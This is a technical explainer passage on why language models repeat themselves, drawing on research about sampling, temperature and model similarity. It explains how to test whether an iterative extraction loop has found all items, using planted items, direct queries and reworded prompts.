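Language models often repeat themselves. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They tested 14 models and identified two causes. The models give most of the probability to a few valid continuations, and they rank many others below invalid ones. The loss of valid continuations compounds as the text gets longer. If a cut-off on unlikely tokens removes a fifth of them at each of ten steps, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the valid outputs remain possible.

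The usual remedy is to raise the *temperature*, which makes the model more likely to choose unlikely tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that much of the extra probability goes to invalid tokens, so a higher temperature can add errors along with rare valid answers. Larger models were only slightly better. They tested open-ended writing, and the effect may be smaller in extraction, where the source text limits the range of sensible answers. In the Babylon experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had little effect on the number of entities or the overlap between runs.

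A model that repeats itself may still be able to produce something new. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The models often repeated themselves, but sampling on this scale also produced original poems, particularly in response to unusual prompts. The paper recommends explicitly asking for unique content.

Showing the model its earlier answers is one way to prompt new items, but it can make the model repeat itself instead. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, compared separate draws from a fixed prompt with a running list in which the model sees its previous answers. The separate draws generally came closer to the intended distribution, and longer running lists made the smaller models repeat themselves. These were early open-weight models, and Renda and colleagues think that better settings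 might reverse the result. Still, if a gleaning loop stops finding new items, a fresh run without the list is easy to try.

Both estimates can also be too low when rounds repeat the same items. Suppose three rounds of the easy/hard example return the same 60 true items. No item appears in only one round, so Good–Turing predicts no new items and Chao2 estimates a total of 60, although 40 items are missing. The estimators also miss items that the model can never find. Both therefore work best when the rounds differ in ways that change which items the model finds.

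The following tests help to tell the three causes apart.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The source is exhausted | Add known items to a copy of the document and run the loop again | The loop finds nearly all of them |
| The model cannot find the rest | Ask directly about a true item that the loop missed, with the passage in the prompt | The model still fails to recognise it |
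| The samples are too alike | Reword the prompt, split the text differently or hide the earlier list | The same model finds new true items |

The first test is similar to Song's experiment with planted errors. If the loop finds 20 out of 20 planted items, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such items below about 15%. Planted items may be easier to find than natural ones, so they should include the kinds the generator tends to overlook, such as relations spread over two sentences.

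The second test needs at least one true item that the loop missed, and finding one usually requires a person to read a few pages. If the model recognises the item when asked about it, the loop needs a more specific prompt or smaller chunks rather than a stronger model. If it doesn't, another model is worth trying. If the second model also finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the list is complete, because different models can produce similar output. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 models, cites a study of 26,000 open-ended prompts in which the similarity between models was even stronger than the repetition within each one.

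For the third test, changing the prompt or the text is more dependable than changing the temperature. *The One-Word Census* cites evidence that companies do not reliably apply the sampling settings that users request, so a run set to a higher temperature may use the same temperature as the last one. Any new items still need checking against the source, because a reworded prompt can produce new hallucinations.
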